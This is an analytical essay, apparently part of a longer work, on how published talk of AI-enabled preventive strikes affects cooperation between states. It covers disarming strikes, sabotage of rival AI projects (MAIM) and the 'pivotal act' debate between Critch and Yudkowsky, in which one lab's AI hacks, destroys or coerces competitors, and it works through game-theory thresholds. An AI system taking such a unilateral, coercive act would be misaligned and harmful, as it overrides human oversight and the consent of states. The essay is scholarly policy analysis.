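# What describing AI-enabled pre-emptive military action does to cooperation between states

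## What is being described, and how words could change what states do

Strategists have long written about attacking an enemy before it can attack. With advanced artificial intelligence (AI), one state might disarm another, or it might destroy a rival's AI before the rival finishes building it. Researchers, technology executives and officials have written openly about both possibilities, especially since 2024. Most of them have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches humans across most tasks, or superintelligence, which far exceeds them. Most also have in mind the United States and China. Each government can read what the other country's writers publish, and doing so could make it less trusting or harder to negotiate with, even if the attacks described would never work.

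### Two actions that share a name

A state that uses AI to disarm a rival is using it as a weapon, to find and destroy the forces the rival could retaliate with. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports analysts' worries that AI might locate missile submarines and mobile launchers, or help to build a missile defence that lets nothing through. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the boldest version of the claim in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that the advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

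When a state attacks a rival's AI project, the AI is the target. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) lists data centres and chip factories among the targets of such an attack, which could use cyber operations, conventional weapons or tactical nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based a theory of deterrence on the possibility of these attacks. In their theory, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states keep one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

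The state that is ahead in AI may be tempted to disarm a rival, but this requires AI of a kind that may never exist. Attacking a rival's AI project is mainly a temptation for the state that is behind, and missiles and malware no better than today's might be enough. The two are connected because states would usually attack a project out of fear that its owner will later use the result to disarm or dominate others. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, distinguish between going to war to secure the advantages of AGI and going to war to deny them to rivals, and ask whether states might do either. Some AI safety writers have also discussed a "pivotal act", in which the first holder of a powerful AI uses it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one,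 making AI both the weapon and the target.

Writers often call all of this "pre-emptive", and the word is usually wrong. A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes the enemy is about to attack, and preventively when no attack is imminent but it wants to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later. Katzke and Futerman describe a "preemptive attack" on American infrastructure meant to stop a superintelligence project from being completed. Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, imagines China launching a "pre-emptive military strike" to keep the United States from acquiring overwhelming power. American forces are not about to attack anyone in either case, so both attacks are preventive, the term that Hendrycks and colleagues and the RAND authors use.

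The looser usage has some merit. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of only months could be decisive, and if he is right, a frightened government might see a rival's finished system much as it would see bombers on the runway. An attack would be truly pre-emptive if the system existed and intelligence showed its owner preparing to use it within days. But most of the proposals concern unfinished systems, so the attacker has to rely on forecasts that the project will succeed, that success will bring the power to disarm others, and that the owner will use that power.

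The distinction also affects how a rival interprets the threat. A state can lower the risk of a pre-emptive attack by visibly not preparing an attack of its own, but to avoid a preventive attack it has to stop getting stronger. That is a far greater demand when the technology involved may also drive its economy.

### Why a lead in AI could frighten a rival

The forecast behind most of these arguments is that AI will bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz recounts that Bostrom defined it as advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) adopt a definition in which the holder gets its way across all levers of power and can keep doing so indefinitely. Advocates of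 an American lead tend to use other words. Aschenbrenner wrote of a "decisive economic and military advantage", and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote of "robust military superiority".

It is far from clear that AI could deliver such a thing. A state would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it would accept, and that level is very low. Katzke and Futerman observe that the United States might be able to win an all-out war with China but be unwilling to lose one large city to do so. By that standard, a strike that destroys 99 of 100 missiles can fail, because the remaining missile could destroy a city.

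Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against Racing to AGI* that the size of the gap between rivals also matters. Even if AI at some high capability level N would overpower anyone who still had today's AI, at level 1, it would not necessarily overpower an opponent at level N−1. In a close race the runner-up would be at about N−1, so a decisive advantage over today's AI does not show that the leader could overpower the runner-up.

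A rival can feel threatened even while these doubts remain. Patell and Guest argue that merely perceiving a threat of this kind could raise the risk of preventive action against the United States, even if the feat is technically impossible. This concern predates the current wave of AI. In a World Economic Forum (2018) article on RAND research, the nuclear security specialist Edward Geist warned that new AI capabilities might make people think they will lose if they hesitate.

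Such fears grow under the "security dilemma", a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that groups living side by side with no authority above them gather power to be safe from one another. Each gain makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, which drives further competition.

The historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar idea at about the same time. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, a 1950 lecture, he described great wars as growing out of a predicament that brings parties who are each partly right into conflict, while each at the time sees only the enemy's guilt. His 1951 book *History and Human Relations* stressed a failure of imagination, in which statesmen who know their own intentions are harmless cannot feel the fear those intentions cause in others.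 Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders overcoming this mutual suspicion, and he and Herz disagreed on this point, according to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, an article on Herz.

The security dilemma can start with ordinary steps. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* (2022) lists building arms, putting forces on alert and forming alliances. Missile defence can have the same effect. The administration of George W. Bush presented its interceptors as protection against a few missiles from Iran or North Korea. *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (Booth and Wheeler, 2008) reports critics' reply that the United States could strike first and use the interceptors to stop whatever missiles survived. The same interceptors fit either interpretation. When each side acts on the more threatening one, their mutual fear grows in what scholars call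 a spiral.

Booth and Wheeler divide the security dilemma into a dilemma of interpretation, which is whether the other side's preparations are defensive or offensive, and a dilemma of response, which is whether to deter or reassure. Descriptions of AI attacks mostly affect interpretation. A published argument for using AI to disarm China is much less ambiguous than an interceptor or a data centre, although it may represent only its writer's view.

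### Who is describing, and to whom

How much such an argument reveals depends on where it comes from, and four kinds of description need separating.

Private analysis includes classified studies, war plans and memoranda to ministers, none of which the rival is meant to see. It can still affect the rival by changing what the author's government buys and deploys. The rival then sees the deployment but not the reasoning, unless a spy or a leak reveals it.

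Anyone can read published research, and the people who write it command no military forces. Examples include the RAND working paper and a 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Such research can conclude that there is little cause for alarm. Patell and Guest place the RAND paper at the low end of opinion on how likely preventive conflict is, and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

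Advocacy by a public figure carries a name that foreign officials recognise. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), for example, Amodei hopes that military superiority might lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union dissolved. A text can also be of two kinds at once. *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks and colleagues set out MAIM, reads as strategic analysis, but one of its authors, Eric Schmidt, is a public figure who used to run Google.

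Declaratory policy is what a government officially says about when it would use force. It is rarer than offhand remarks by senior officials. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump proclaiming in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Even though he is president, this is advocacy for winning a race rather than declaratory policy, because he did not specify any circumstance in which the United States would attack anyone.

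Foreign readers may not respect these boundaries. Patell and Guest cite a finding about AlphaGo, DeepMind's superhuman system for playing the board game Go: Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's capabilities as an extension of American state power. That finding concerns technology, not opinions, so it does not show that Beijing reads an executive's essay as a government plan. But it makes that mistake easy to imagine, especially since Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have accepted American military contracts worth up to $200 million.

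### Three routes from words to conduct

A description could change a rival's beliefs about what is technically possible. Patell and Guest point out that a foreign government may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage can exist, or that the United States is on course to get one. A detailed description from well-informed people is evidence on both points.

Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that this complacency, though dangerous in other ways, may lower the risk of preventive war. The newsletter Import AI quotes the RAND study, under its later title *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, as finding that attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for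 being first. The newsletter points out that explaining powerful AI to leaders may therefore move them toward the beliefs that make attack look attractive. Explanations can also make attack less attractive, since a convincing demonstration that submarines will stay hidden should calm whoever reads it.

A description could also change beliefs about the speaker's intentions. Patell and Guest list uncertainty about intentions as their third doubt. Even a government that expects the United States to gain the power to threaten its survival may not be sure that Washington would want to use it. Booth and Wheeler write that words as well as actions can raise tension between states that only want to be safe. Katzke and Futerman connect words to tension in the case of AI by citing Amodei's phrases just before they warn that rivals might risk war to stop an American project they see as an existential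 threat.

How much words can do by this route depends on an old dispute about whether states revise their beliefs about a rival's intentions or simply assume the worst. The political scientist Barry Posen wrote that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible". If governments reason like that, an American essay about disarming China would not change what Beijing already assumes, and a promise of restraint would achieve equally little. Patell and Guest take the opposite view, that a modest gain in a rival's confidence might be enough to keep it from attacking. Reassurance can help only if states do revise their beliefs about intentions, and if they do, threatening words can also cause harm.

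Finally, a text can change what a rival state does through that state's domestic politics, even if its leaders believe none of it. A ministry can quote the foreign text to argue for a larger budget, and a company can quote it to argue for lighter regulation. Similar uses of China in American politics are well documented. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing in 2023 that regulation might slow American industry and let China go faster. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely found that its report cited no evidence that the Chinese government intended to build AGI for a decisive advantage. Mateusz fears a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which the American programme starts the race that was used to justify it. Chinese institutions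 probably use American statements in the same way at times, but the American examples do not prove that they do.

### What to watch, and why cause is hard to find

If these routes matter, the effects should appear in trust, arms spending, the dispersal and secrecy of AI projects, talks, and agreements. Trust is the hardest to observe, because it shows mainly in private records and in what officials are willing to leave unverified. Arms spending is easier to count but slow to change. Dispersal and secrecy would be the most direct response to talk of attacking AI projects, since a state that sees its data centres on a list of targets can spread them out, bury them or stop publishing where they are. Talks may change in whether they happen, at what level and on which subjects, and states may sign agreements without keeping them. These effects need not all change in the same direction, since a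 frightened government may trust other states less and still be keener to talk to them.

The main difficulty in showing that talk of pre-emption leads states to arm is that hostile relations produce both. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status already raises fears of a war between the United States and China. The dispute gives American analysts a reason to write about striking first and both governments a reason to buy weapons. The number of alarming essays would therefore rise and fall with military budgets even if no official read them. Progress in AI has a similar effect, since each advance makes attack scenarios seem more worth writing about and AI programmes more worth funding. Causation may also run the other way, if a rival's build-up prompts the essays.

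Booth and Wheeler note that mistrust is greatest between states with a record of conflict, so the same description may do real damage between enemies but have no effect between friendly governments. To isolate the influence of the words, researchers would have to hold the level of hostility fixed and vary only the description, or find officials who gave the description as their reason for acting.

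## Pivotal acts: the argument that planning one destroys trust

In 2022 AI safety researchers debated whether planning to stop everyone else's AI by force would make the world more dangerous, even if nobody carried out the plan. They called such a step a "pivotal act", an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They had companies in mind more than governments, but the argument is about fear between rivals, so much of it applies to states.

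### An act that its author would not name

The original definition of "pivotal act" is broader than the way most people now use the term. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI safety, applies it to "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". An act qualifies if it settles the danger from AI in humanity's favour, or makes that much more likely. Several of the entry's examples involve no attack. In one, an AI copies fifty researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, giving them decades or centuries of working time to learn how to make AI safe. Another is enhancing human intelligence until the best minds clearly surpass any alive today. Only one example has the AI prevent all hostile superintelligences from arising, with "acceptable amounts of collateral damage".

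*“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* dates the spread of the term to 2020 and 2021 and suggests that most people picked it up from context without reading the entry. The 2022 dispute was only about forcible acts.

Arbital also limits what may count as pivotal. The entry warns against justifying a project by indirect benefits that come through a large pool many other things contribute to, such as "friendliness of nations toward each other". The aim was to stop researchers from passing off easy work as vital. The rule doesn't excuse an act that wrecks relations between states, but people who use it to search for pivotal acts look for large, direct effects and have learned to distrust arguments that depend on diplomacy, so they could easily overlook damage to trust.

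In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argued that a drastic act was necessary. He expected that within two years of one group becoming able to destroy the world with AI, five more would be able to, because AI chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading. In his view, restraint by all the most powerful groups would only delay this, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. He concluded that while few groups have AGI, one of them must use it to stop the rest from destroying the world. He saw no gentle way to do this, because an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop everyone.

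Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", which means releasing microscopic machines to find and destroy the chips that train AI. He wrote that he would not want anyone to do this, because the machines would have to work in an environment too complicated for them to be safe. He chose the example because "all known pivotal acts are currently outside the Overton Window", the range of ideas that people will accept in public debate. If someone objects, he can answer that he does not advocate burning GPUs and only means to show roughly how much power a pivotal act would take.

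Readers of the passage therefore learn that the public example differs from what Yudkowsky would want done. The example also has a technical use, because he tests proposals for safe AI by asking whether the resulting system could do something that large. An intelligence analyst in another country would learn how drastic the act must be, but not what it would target, who would carry it out or what it would spare. The analyst might find a specific plan with stated limits less alarming. In 2022, though, the analyst could reasonably have ignored the passage, since neither MIRI nor anyone else had an AI capable of such an act.

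### What Critch thought the intention would do

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), published some weeks before *AGI Ruin*, the Berkeley AI researcher Andrew Critch attacked the kind of plan that *AGI Ruin*'s reasoning supports. He wrote that he had heard the argument for such a plan from dozens of people. Some were joking or half joking, but at least a dozen told him they meant it.

Critch imagines an institution that intends to build AGI and use it to shut down every other AGI project. It might hack into competitors' computers, send tiny robots to destroy their hardware, ruin them with automated media campaigns, or demonstrate its power and threaten them. His main point is that this intention has effects years before the institution can act on it.

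Some of those effects are internal. The project's leaders need to recruit people who will accept a hostile stance toward the rest of the world. Such people distrust neighbouring institutions, which then stop wanting to work with them. As the team grows and its members no longer all know one another, a newcomer who questions the plan starts to look like someone who might betray it. If the team gets a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can shut it down or defend themselves. Critch expects rash decisions at that point, some of which could cause the catastrophe the plan was meant to prevent.

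Critch argues that other laboratories would also react, by racing and by becoming afraid. They would find out about the plan through staff who change jobs, among other channels. They would race because the first to finish would control the future and get to impose its own theory of how to make AI safe. They would be afraid because the laboratory has shown that it would invade their property, and an attack on hardware might go wrong and hurt people nearby. Both reactions lead competitors to take more risks, and in a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that they may hurry to carry out a pivotal act of their own first. He also thinks the laboratory's chief executive should be nervous, because employees willing to violate other people's boundaries for the greater good might one day copy the AI onto a thumb drive and use it against their employer.

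Critch says much less about governments. The sequel mentions the violation of "state boundaries" and the dynamics "between labs and militaries", but it does not explain what a government would do if it learned of such a plan. At least two commenters on the posts expected the nearest government to seize the laboratory and its AI at once.

Critch accepts both premises of the case for a pivotal act: that unsafe AGI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects carried on after the first group built safe AGI, one of them would probably build an unsafe one. He denies that the first group must therefore destroy its competitors' hardware. Well before it had AGI, the group would probably have other surprising capabilities, which it could demonstrate to influential outsiders to win their help with regulation. He even supports developing ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, such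 as non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, but he objects to AGI developers planning to build them.

In the sequel, Critch calls his alternative a "pivotal outcome" reached by a "pivotal process". As a simplified example, he describes an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. Imposing this on the world would be a pivotal act if one institution did it alone. But if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part, the world would change piece by piece and nobody would appear to be seizing control. Critch claims that trying to coordinate in this way is safer and more practical than relying on one institution, though he does not predict that the states and companies would succeed.

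### The replies

Many of the objections were that the alternative would not work. One commenter under Critch's post wrote that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan", and that people who favour a pivotal act generally do so because they doubt that anyone can persuade bodies like the United Nations. Another pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. This commenter said that demonstrations of what the research can do had not led the world to ban it, and asked why demonstrations of AI would do better.

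A related objection was that Critch had listed the drawbacks of one strategy without comparing it with the other. The objector granted that a unilateral plan would cause trouble, but believed, without giving an argument, that aiming for one raised the chance of success by orders of magnitude, even after allowing for how others would react. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* contains a partial answer, which is that the side effects of the intention might "prevent the act from even happening". For example, a laboratory would not raise its chances if its plan frightened its government into seizing it. Most of the disagreement is about how likely this is, and neither side offered a way to estimate it.

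In the comments on the sequel, Yudkowsky replied that the immune system would be just as coercive. He asked what violence Critch had in mind for countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers, and who would control the drones. He said he had used the phrase "burn all GPUs" in order "to be frank about these things being scary", and that vagueness makes a proposal sound gentler than it is. An engineer in the same discussion asked what the system would do if it were based in the United States and detected a rogue AI in China or Russia. If it fired, China or Russia would see an American attack, however many institutions had helped to build the system.

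Yudkowsky's point about vagueness is good, but it also applies to his own stand-in, which makes the scale of the act clear but not its content. Nor does the point fully answer Critch, because some of the harm Critch describes depends on who holds the power and who had a say in creating it. For example, a country that helped design the immune system would at least know its rules.

The longest reply to the sequel defended open discussion. Its author thought a pivotal act would very likely be necessary, and feared a norm that would make large parts of the strategy "villainous and not to be talked about". Under such a norm, a group unable to debate its options might rush into a bad one at the last moment. He also argued that a project that gives up pivotal acts becomes less likely to cause a disaster itself, but that people in general are no safer if another project then causes one.

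Open debate exposes bad plans, and it can show that an act would take more than its advocates think. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Critch's post pointed out that melting the world's GPUs would not be pivotal unless something also stopped people from making new ones. *We should think about the pivotal act again*, a post written after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, likewise faults the idea for focusing on hardware and neglecting people and power structures. But a rival government can follow the same reasoning. It would conclude that a single raid could never be enough, and that whoever carried out the act would have to police the rival's industry indefinitely.

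### Intention, disclosure or capability

Critch attributes the harm to the intention, but his examples don't separate three possible causes: holding the plan, letting others learn of it, and being able to carry it out.

If a laboratory kept its plan for a pivotal act secret, the internal effects would remain, because they depend on whom it hires and what its staff expect to do. Its relations with others might suffer too, because people who regard everyone as a future target are poor partners even when they say nothing. But competitors cannot fear a plan they don't know about. The fear in Critch's account therefore requires disclosure, which he expects because of staff turnover.

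The jokes are the opposite case, in which people talk about a plan they may not have and could not carry out. Critch wrote partly to discourage them, because "ambiguous joking" about melting chip factories could frighten people as the technology advanced. How much it frightens them should depend on how close they think the speaker, or someone the speaker can influence, is to being able to do it, so a joke from the head of a leading laboratory matters more than the same joke from a conference guest.

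A laboratory's capability can also cause fear when it has no plan to use it. If one laboratory could disable all the others, they would worry whatever it said, because a new chief executive or a frightened government could quickly change its intentions. This is a commitment problem, because the laboratory cannot bind itself not to exploit its future strength. One commenter proposed a compromise in which nobody would found a company in order to commit a pivotal act, but a group that found itself able to commit one perhaps should. This would spare the company the hiring problems Critch describes, but it would do little for trust, because every leading laboratory would become a potential attacker once it had that capability.

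The argument is strongest for the period before anyone has the capability, when competitors are still guessing and a known intention sets one laboratory apart. Even then, the effect of such a plan on racing would be hard to detect, because companies also race for money and prestige. Critch had no example of a laboratory that had adopted such a plan and suffered for it, and he presents the internal troubles as a prediction. He reports that the successful laboratories did not espouse the plan, but this does not show that espousing it would have made them fail.

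Some differences between states and laboratories strengthen the argument, and others weaken it. A state cannot call the police when threatened, as a company can, so a known intention to attack should frighten it more. But states already expect foreign armed forces to have plans for attacking them, so learning of one more may change little, and a state with nuclear weapons can threaten to retaliate. States also learn of such plans through leaks, espionage and published essays, rather than through staff turnover as laboratories do.

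Critch's remedy is also less reassuring to states than to companies. He thinks humanity should be able to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, and he lists "an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely" as one such emergency. Giving that power to governments instead of a company might calm other companies, but a country that expects others to call it irresponsible would have more to fear from a foreign air force than from a company.

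### Force under an agreement

In March 2023 Yudkowsky made a different proposal in *TIME* magazine. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and for immediate international agreements to keep the work from moving elsewhere. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, the others should be willing to destroy the data centre with an airstrike, and should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the halt. Some readers thought he was calling for violence by individuals or for a nuclear first strike. He replied that he meant neither and was describing how states would enforce an international agreement.

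The proposal depends on the exception Yudkowsky allowed for in *AGI Ruin*, a complete halt to AI progress everywhere, which would remove the need for any one group to act alone. States would not need a powerful AI to carry it out, because existing aircraft and missiles can destroy a building. Foreign governments therefore have far more reason to believe this threat than "burn all GPUs", although Yudkowsky has no authority to order a strike.

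MIRI has since drafted the kind of agreement Yudkowsky had in mind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes to halt dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to current, safe applications. Yudkowsky wrote of airstrikes, but the draft treaty describes the use of force in legal terms. It provides for protective actions against those who pursue superintelligence, including states that have not joined, with force as a last resort.

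Agreed enforcement should damage trust less than a pivotal act would. A member state knows in advance what conduct would bring an attack and can avoid it. It has also had a say in the rules and, if the agreement provides for inspection, in how others will judge whether it broke them. Most importantly, the enforcers have to stop building superintelligence too. A laboratory that carries out a pivotal act keeps its own AI, and with it the power to dominate everyone whose hardware it has destroyed. Under a halt with no exceptions, the United States could not bomb a Chinese data centre and carry on building superintelligence without openly breaking the agreement. A Chinese government that fears American domination would care more about that constraint on the United States than about the legal wording.

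These advantages are smaller for a state that never signed the treaty. An airstrike on its data centre would be a preventive attack by a coalition, whatever the treaty called it. The state might still find the coalition less threatening than a single rival, because the coalition's members have given up the same technology and the state can avoid attack by giving it up too. But it would be doing so under threat of force, when it had a legal right to build the technology.

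The signatories may also not have consented freely. One method on Critch's list is to demonstrate a powerful weapon and then bargain with competitors to shut down "or else". If states signed a treaty because another state had such a weapon, they would be formally agreeing to a pivotal act. States can refuse terms they dislike if they negotiate before anyone has a decisive lead, but they may have no choice afterwards.

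The agreement would be harder to enforce against its strongest members. A coalition could bomb a data centre in a weak country at little risk to itself, but bombing one in the United States or China could start a nuclear war. Each of those two governments would therefore have to rely mainly on the other's interest in keeping the agreement and on early warning of a breach. Under MAIM, the great powers would also face the danger of attacking one another's AI projects, but without having agreed to any rules.

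Preparing to enforce the agreement would itself create suspicion. The members would need lists of data centres, intelligence on what each one was doing, and weapons able to reach them. A government planning a unilateral attack would need the same things, so the preparations would be as ambiguous as missile defence. Inspectors could help by confirming that the enforcers had stopped their own large training runs, which a state planning to win the race would be unlikely to do.

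## Models of fear: when expecting a first strike ends restraint

Inspectors can help only if governments would hold back once they expected their rivals to do the same. Political scientists and economists have modelled that choice since the early Cold War, mostly for nuclear weapons, and several recent papers apply similar models to AI. These models can help work out which beliefs would have to change, and by how much, before a government that prefers restraint gives it up, but they can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

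### Striking out of fear

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be content for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. It can arise even when neither man wants to attack, as long as shooting first gives an advantage and neither can be sure of the other. If each man knew that the other could survive the first shot and return fire, neither would have much reason to shoot first. For the same reason, Cold War strategists wanted missiles that an enemy could not destroy on the ground.

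Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, argued that two conditions make such fears better or worse. The first is whether attacking is easier than defending. If it is, a state that waits may lose everything, so even a peaceful government has reason to strike early in a crisis. The second is whether defensive forces look different from offensive ones. If they do, a peaceful state can show that it is peaceful by buying only defensive forces. Jervis thought the world was most dangerous when attack was easier and nobody could tell the two kinds of force apart.

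Writers who expect AI to disarm nuclear powers describe a world in which attack has the advantage. Experts disagree about whether states could tell defensive from offensive AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are pessimistic in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. According to the editors' introduction, they think civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so monitors would have to look deep into a state's military and economic secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* accepts this for AI in general but makes an exception for superintelligence, because such a project would need the largest data centres and would stand out from ordinary civilian work. That exception may not last, since the paper concedes that better algorithms, or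 training spread across many sites, would make a project harder to recognise.

### How much trust restraint takes

Suppose two states each choose whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. Each values the outcome at 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. Each therefore does better by matching the choice it expects from its rival, since holding back yields 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and racing yields 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. This is an assurance game, which *The Manhattan Trap* calls a trust dilemma.

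If p is the probability that the rival will restrain itself, restraint is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Restraint is the better choice when p is above 2/3. If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 3.5, perhaps because the government has come to believe that the winner could disarm everyone else, p must be above 0.8. If the payoff rises above 4, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

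Other changes in belief move the threshold too:

| What the government believes | Both restrain | Restrain alone | Race alone | Both race | Probability of restraint required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| A lone racer gains more | 4 | 0 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.80 |
| A state that restrains itself alone loses more | 4 | −4 | 3 | 2 | 0.86 |
| Both of these | 4 | −4 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.92 |
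| A race between two states is more dangerous | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |

Describing AI as a disarming weapon would tend to move a reader towards the fourth row, because it makes winning look better and losing look worse. But a small change matters only to a government already near the threshold. If the threshold rose from 0.67 to 0.8, a government that put the chance of its rival's restraint at 75 per cent would switch to racing. A government at 50 per cent would already have been racing, and one at 90 per cent would still show restraint. Each government also has to guess what the other has concluded. If Washington thinks that Beijing was near its threshold and has just read something alarming, Washington should expect less restraint from Beijing, even if nothing in the text surprised Washington.

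The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory of trust on games of this kind in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). He defines trust as the belief that a rival would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Some states have the preferences in the table, while others would exploit a trusting partner, and nobody can observe directly which kind a rival is. Trusting a rival's motives is not enough, because a state that wants mutual restraint will still race if it distrusts the other side. Suppose Beijing is 90 per cent sure that Washington wants mutual restraint. To be 2/3 sure overall that Washington will hold back, it must also believe that a Washington that wants restraint would feel safe enough to choose it at least 74 per cent of the time. An American essay about Chinese first strikes could therefore worry Chinese readers by showing that Americans are afraid, even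 if it reveals nothing bad about American aims.

*The Manhattan Trap* gives an optimistic estimate of how much trust restraint would take. In its illustrative game, if the payoffs are read so that they match the text, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, a mutual race 1, racing alone 2 and restraint alone 0. Restraint is then the better choice if the rival has more than a one in nine chance of restraining itself. The threshold is low because the paper argues that a race would bring war, loss of control over the AI or the end of democracy, and so values mutual restraint ten times as highly as a mutual race.

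Another example in the same paper implies that the United States would need 90 per cent confidence in Chinese restraint before holding back itself. In it, the United States believes that developing superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will develop superintelligence if the United States does not, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead, though it is 80 per cent confident of Chinese restraint. The example leaves out the dangers of war and domestic tyranny that the paper relies on elsewhere. Nobody has measured any of these payoffs, so the paper shows that a race could be an assurance game, but not how much trust the players would need.

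Talk of attacking AI projects has a different effect in this game from talk of using AI to disarm rivals. If, under the starting payoffs, a lone racer has an even chance of being sabotaged and ending up with −2, racing alone is worth 0.5 on average instead of 3, and the required probability of restraint falls to 0.36. States that practise MAIM would be relying on this effect. It disappears if a state expects an attack whether it races or not, because restraint then gives it no protection.

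### The price of a first strike

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, sets out a simple condition for a first strike on a nuclear-armed rival. Let V be what the attacker gains if the strike destroys the rival's weapons, p the probability that it does, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of the attack. The attacker can expect pV − (1 − p)D − I. If it waits, the status quo continues and it gains nothing. It therefore attacks only if the prize is worth more than

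V* = (I + (1 − p)D) / p

Take I = 10 and D = 100, figures chosen only for illustration. A government that gives the strike a 50 per cent chance of success needs a prize of 120. If it comes to believe the chance is 90 per cent, a prize of about 22 is enough. The required prize falls only because the government has become more confident in its weapons, not because the rival has changed or the government has become greedier.

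The fall would be much less alarming if retaliation did more damage. If D were 10,000, which is closer to how a government might see the loss of its cities, a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success would still need a prize of more than 1,100. For a prize of 22 to be enough, the attacker would have to be about 99.9 per cent sure of success. Against a nuclear power, then, AI that merely improved the odds would not end restraint, but a belief that success was practically certain could.

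Waiting is also safe in Tan's formula, but Schelling's point was that it may not be. If D is again 100 and the government sees a 20 per cent chance that, if it waits, the rival will strike first and do damage of 100, its expected loss from waiting is 20. With a 90 per cent chance of success, the prize it needs to justify attacking falls from 22 to zero, so it would attack merely to avoid being attacked. With an even chance of success, it would still need a prize of 80. Descriptions of AI as a disarming weapon could make a government both more confident in its own strike and more afraid of the rival's.

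James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed a chapter to Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI could ever justify such confidence. A disarming strike has to work the first time against a rival that is trying to make it fail, and nobody can test it beforehand. Fearon imagines several AI capabilities and looks for a way to counter each. If AI could break into the computers that control nuclear weapons, the rival could disconnect them from outside networks. If AI perfected missile defence, the rival could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. A general could choose a plan of attack by tossing coins, and AI could not predict the result without information it could not get. Fearon concludes that the chance of a sudden, decisive AI weapon is too small to warrant an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack.

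He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. But he thinks people cannot usefully discuss policy if they assume AI could have any power the laws of physics permit. On that assumption, he argues, the only rational course would be to destroy all AI research immediately, since nobody could trust even their own government with the result. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine.

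Even if Fearon is right, a government will act on what it believes p to be. The collection's editors credit another contributor, Karl Mueller, with the point that stability depends on such beliefs.

### Promises that a stronger state would break

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states ever fight, given that war destroys things they could have divided between them. Part of his answer was the commitment problem.

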